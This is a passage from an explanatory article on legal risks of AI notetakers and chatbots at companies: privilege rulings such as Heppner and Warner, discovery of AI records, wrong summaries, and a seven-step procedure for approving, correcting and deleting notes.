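Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. By the same logic, copying the legal department on the notes of the supplier call would not make the notes privileged. Rakoff added that any privileged information Heppner had typed into Claude lost its protection. An employee who pastes a lawyer's email into a personal chatbot account could therefore lose the protection for that advice.

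The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggest. DLA Piper (2026) reads it as covering documents that a non-lawyer prepared with a public tool whose terms offered no privacy. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) points out that it doesn't bind other courts, and that a business account with a confidentiality promise and no training on inputs might lead to a different result. Rakoff also left open what would have happened if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant who helps a lawyer can.

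Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* accepts that business AI accounts meet the confidentiality requirement for privilege, but notes that an employee who consults one alone is still not talking to a lawyer.

### Rulings that protect AI material

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to showing her work to an opponent. ACEDS's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?* notes that the time for discovery had already ended and that Patti did not examine ChatGPT's privacy terms.

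In March 2026 a Colorado magistrate judge reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X*, another case with a self-represented plaintiff. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*, the judge reasoned that the federal work-product rule does not require a lawyer's involvement, and that sending information through an AI company does not by itself end the protection.

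The Heppner and Warner approaches do conflict, but less than an article in the National Law Review claims. It argues that they can't coexist because one treats the AI as an outsider and the other treats it as a tool. A client usually loses privilege by disclosing a communication to any outsider, but work product generally loses its protection only when it reaches an opponent or is likely to. A court could therefore treat a chatbot as an outsider and still protect a litigant's drafts. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* sides with Rakoff, arguing that a user converses with such a system instead of merely operating it.

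### A notetaker in a meeting with a lawyer

None of these cases involved a notetaker, and CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that courts have not directly decided whether a notetaker's presence ends privilege. Some advice to employers goes further than the rulings. For example, Western Growers' *Lessons Learned* (2026) presents Heppner as a lesson about AI notetaking tools.

If Lindt and Shah ask the company's lawyer about the cracked connectors, the conversation starts out privileged because they are clients talking to a lawyer. It is unclear whether the notetaker's vendor counts as an outsider who breaks the confidentiality. A vendor that may only store and process the text for the company resembles an email provider, which does not normally end privilege, while one that may train on the text is more like Anthropic in Heppner. This is an inference from the rulings, and a company that guesses wrong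 can't make the conversation secret again.

Sharing a summary is a separate risk. Arielle Patrick, a communications adviser, told Fortune that clients often lose privilege when a notetaker sends confidential notes to a group with no lawyer copied in (Angelo (2026), in *your AI notetaker could be your company’s biggest liability*). Patrick gave no cases, and copying in a lawyer isn't the legal test. Employees can generally share legal advice with colleagues who need it for their work, so the main danger is that the summary is automatically emailed to anyone else.

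Under Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued by the New York City Bar Association in December 2025, a lawyer who records a client call with AI must tell the client and get consent. The lawyer should also consider whether a recording serves the client, since informal advice may carry more weight once it is in writing. The lawyer should check any transcript or summary before keeping it. If the client brings an AI notetaker, the lawyer should explain the risk to confidentiality and privilege. The opinion covers professional ethics and does not decide what a court will protect from disclosure.

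### What the other side can ask for

Most company notes are not privileged, so they are open to discovery if they are relevant to a lawsuit. Requests usually cover all documents on a topic, including recordings, transcripts and drafts. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cites the law firm Fisher Phillips, which says employees' lawyers now routinely ask for all three. What staff type into a chatbot can also be disclosed in a lawsuit. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware dispute over payments after a company's sale, the court relied on a chief executive's ChatGPT records, as Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* explains. Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026) warns that employees' questions and the AI's answers may become damaging evidence.

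A company has to preserve relevant records as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be months before anyone files one. Before that point it may delete records under an ordinary policy, a practice the US Supreme Court treated as common and normally lawful in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005). If the company later loses electronic records that it can't replace because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, such as pausing routine deletion, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

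The ATG case also involved deleted messages, because ATG's founder and another investor had used Signal, a messaging app, with automatic deletion switched on. Empery's directors asked the judge to assume that the lost messages would have proved the two were working together. She declined to decide whether to assume this, because the bylaws would not have required ATG to disclose such cooperation anyway. But she found, partly from phone records and the timing of their share purchases, that the founder and the investor had more likely than not discussed their plans for the company.

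### When the summary is wrong

Suppose the supplier sues over the price and obtains the flawed summary, which says that Lindt accepted the offer. Lindt received the notes and never objected, so the supplier can argue that Lindt agreed with them. The manufacturer would have to prove its own document wrong, perhaps three years after the call. CLS Blue Sky Blog warns that transcription errors become hard to identify once memories have faded.

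The ATG case offers no guidance on challenging such a record, since both sides had accepted the transcripts as exhibits and Sidley Austin found no sign that anyone had questioned their reliability. In a contested case, a US court could ask for evidence that the software produces accurate results. The best test would be to play the recording. Without one, the lawyers could question the people who attended, check whether anyone had edited the text, and ask which version of the software produced it. Either side could also use the company's own error tests. If those tests had found one serious error in 20 supplier summaries, the manufacturer could cite that rate to dispute this summary, but would then find it harder to rely on later ones.

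A company can therefore hurt itself by deleting a recording early. US evidence rules normally require the original recording to prove what it contains, but they allow other evidence if the original was lost without bad faith. The manufacturer might then have to dispute an inaccurate transcript without any better evidence.

### Removing the notetaker

Some corporate lawyers now remove AI notetakers before a meeting starts, according to PYMNTS, citing a New York Times article. Amy Dufrane, head of the human resources certification body HRCI, told the Associated Press that companies shouldn't use them at all. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, worries that users don't know where the data goes (Bussewitz, 2026, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*).

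Without the notetaker, a loose remark isn't recorded word for word, but people can still remember it, and Lane had to testify about the board's reasons anyway. An accurate record can also protect a company. In the ATG opinion, the judge cited AI-generated notes as evidence that Lane really did suspect the two investors of acting together, which supported the board's account. And if Reyes later denied having offered £4.60, the recording could help Lindt prove the offer.

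Whether to keep a full record depends on the meeting. It probably does more harm than good when people need to think aloud or take legal advice. A full record makes more sense when two firms are exchanging prices, dates and safety warnings, because the details matter more than the tone and the other side may be recording anyway.

### A procedure for keeping and correcting notes

The steps below draw on the law firms' advice and the rules above. No study has tested them together, and the company's lawyers should adapt them to local law.

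1. **Decide which meetings nobody records.** The list should include board and committee meetings, settlement talks, conversations with a lawyer about legal advice, and managers' private discussions of a grievance or dismissal. A named person, usually a lawyer, can allow an exception in writing. For privileged work, Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* recommends documenting that a lawyer directed the use of AI and choosing a business account with negotiated terms. The ban has to cover live translation as well, because Sidley Austin notes that many such tools transcribe speech before translating it.

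2. **Name the person who approves.** The organiser approves ordinary notes after the participants have checked them. For a board, the company secretary drafts the minutes and the directors approve them. Until then, every page should carry the words "AI draft, not approved".

3. **Mark each correction.** The approved notes should have a short list at the end with the old wording, the new wording, who changed it, when, and the point in the recording that supports the change. For example: "'Lindt accepted the offer' changed to 'Lindt will ask finance', Lindt, 6 March, 04:10." This shows a later reader that somebody compared the notes with the recording.

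4. **Quote what matters before deleting the recording.** Prices, conditions, promises and warnings should appear in the approved notes in the speaker's own words. Reyes's request about the March connectors then survives even after the recording has gone.

5. **Delete the working versions on a fixed schedule.** The table gives a possible one. It fits the 30 days that the supplier's confidentiality agreement allows the notetaker's vendor, as long as the organiser approves the notes within a few days.

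| Version | When to delete it |
|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | 14 days after approval, except for samples kept to test accuracy |
| Draft summary | On approval, including copies in email and shared folders |
| Approved notes of a supplier call | Six years after the contract ends, the usual limit for contract claims in England |
| Board minutes | Never before ten years, the legal minimum in Britain |

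6. **Stop deletion when a dispute looks likely.** A threat to claim money, an injury, a regulator's letter or a formal complaint should be enough. One person should have the power to order the stop and should do so the same day. The order has to reach the notetaker's vendor, because a hold on the company's email won't switch off the vendor's timer, and it has to reach staff who used their own tools. If the company has promised to destroy the other side's information, a lawyer should settle how to keep it lawfully. From then on nobody should edit the existing versions. If someone finds an error, they should add a dated note beside it.

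7. **Trace each error into later documents.** Correcting the notes doesn't correct the budget that someone built on them. The organiser should tell everyone who received the wrong version, then search email, the purchasing system and later summaries for the wrong detail, such as "£4.60" or "30 days". This is much easier if each summary has a reference number that people copy along with any figure they take from it. An AI assistant that searches company files may also repeat the error, so the old version has to leave the index. If a preservation order prevents its deletion, the company can move it to a restricted archive.
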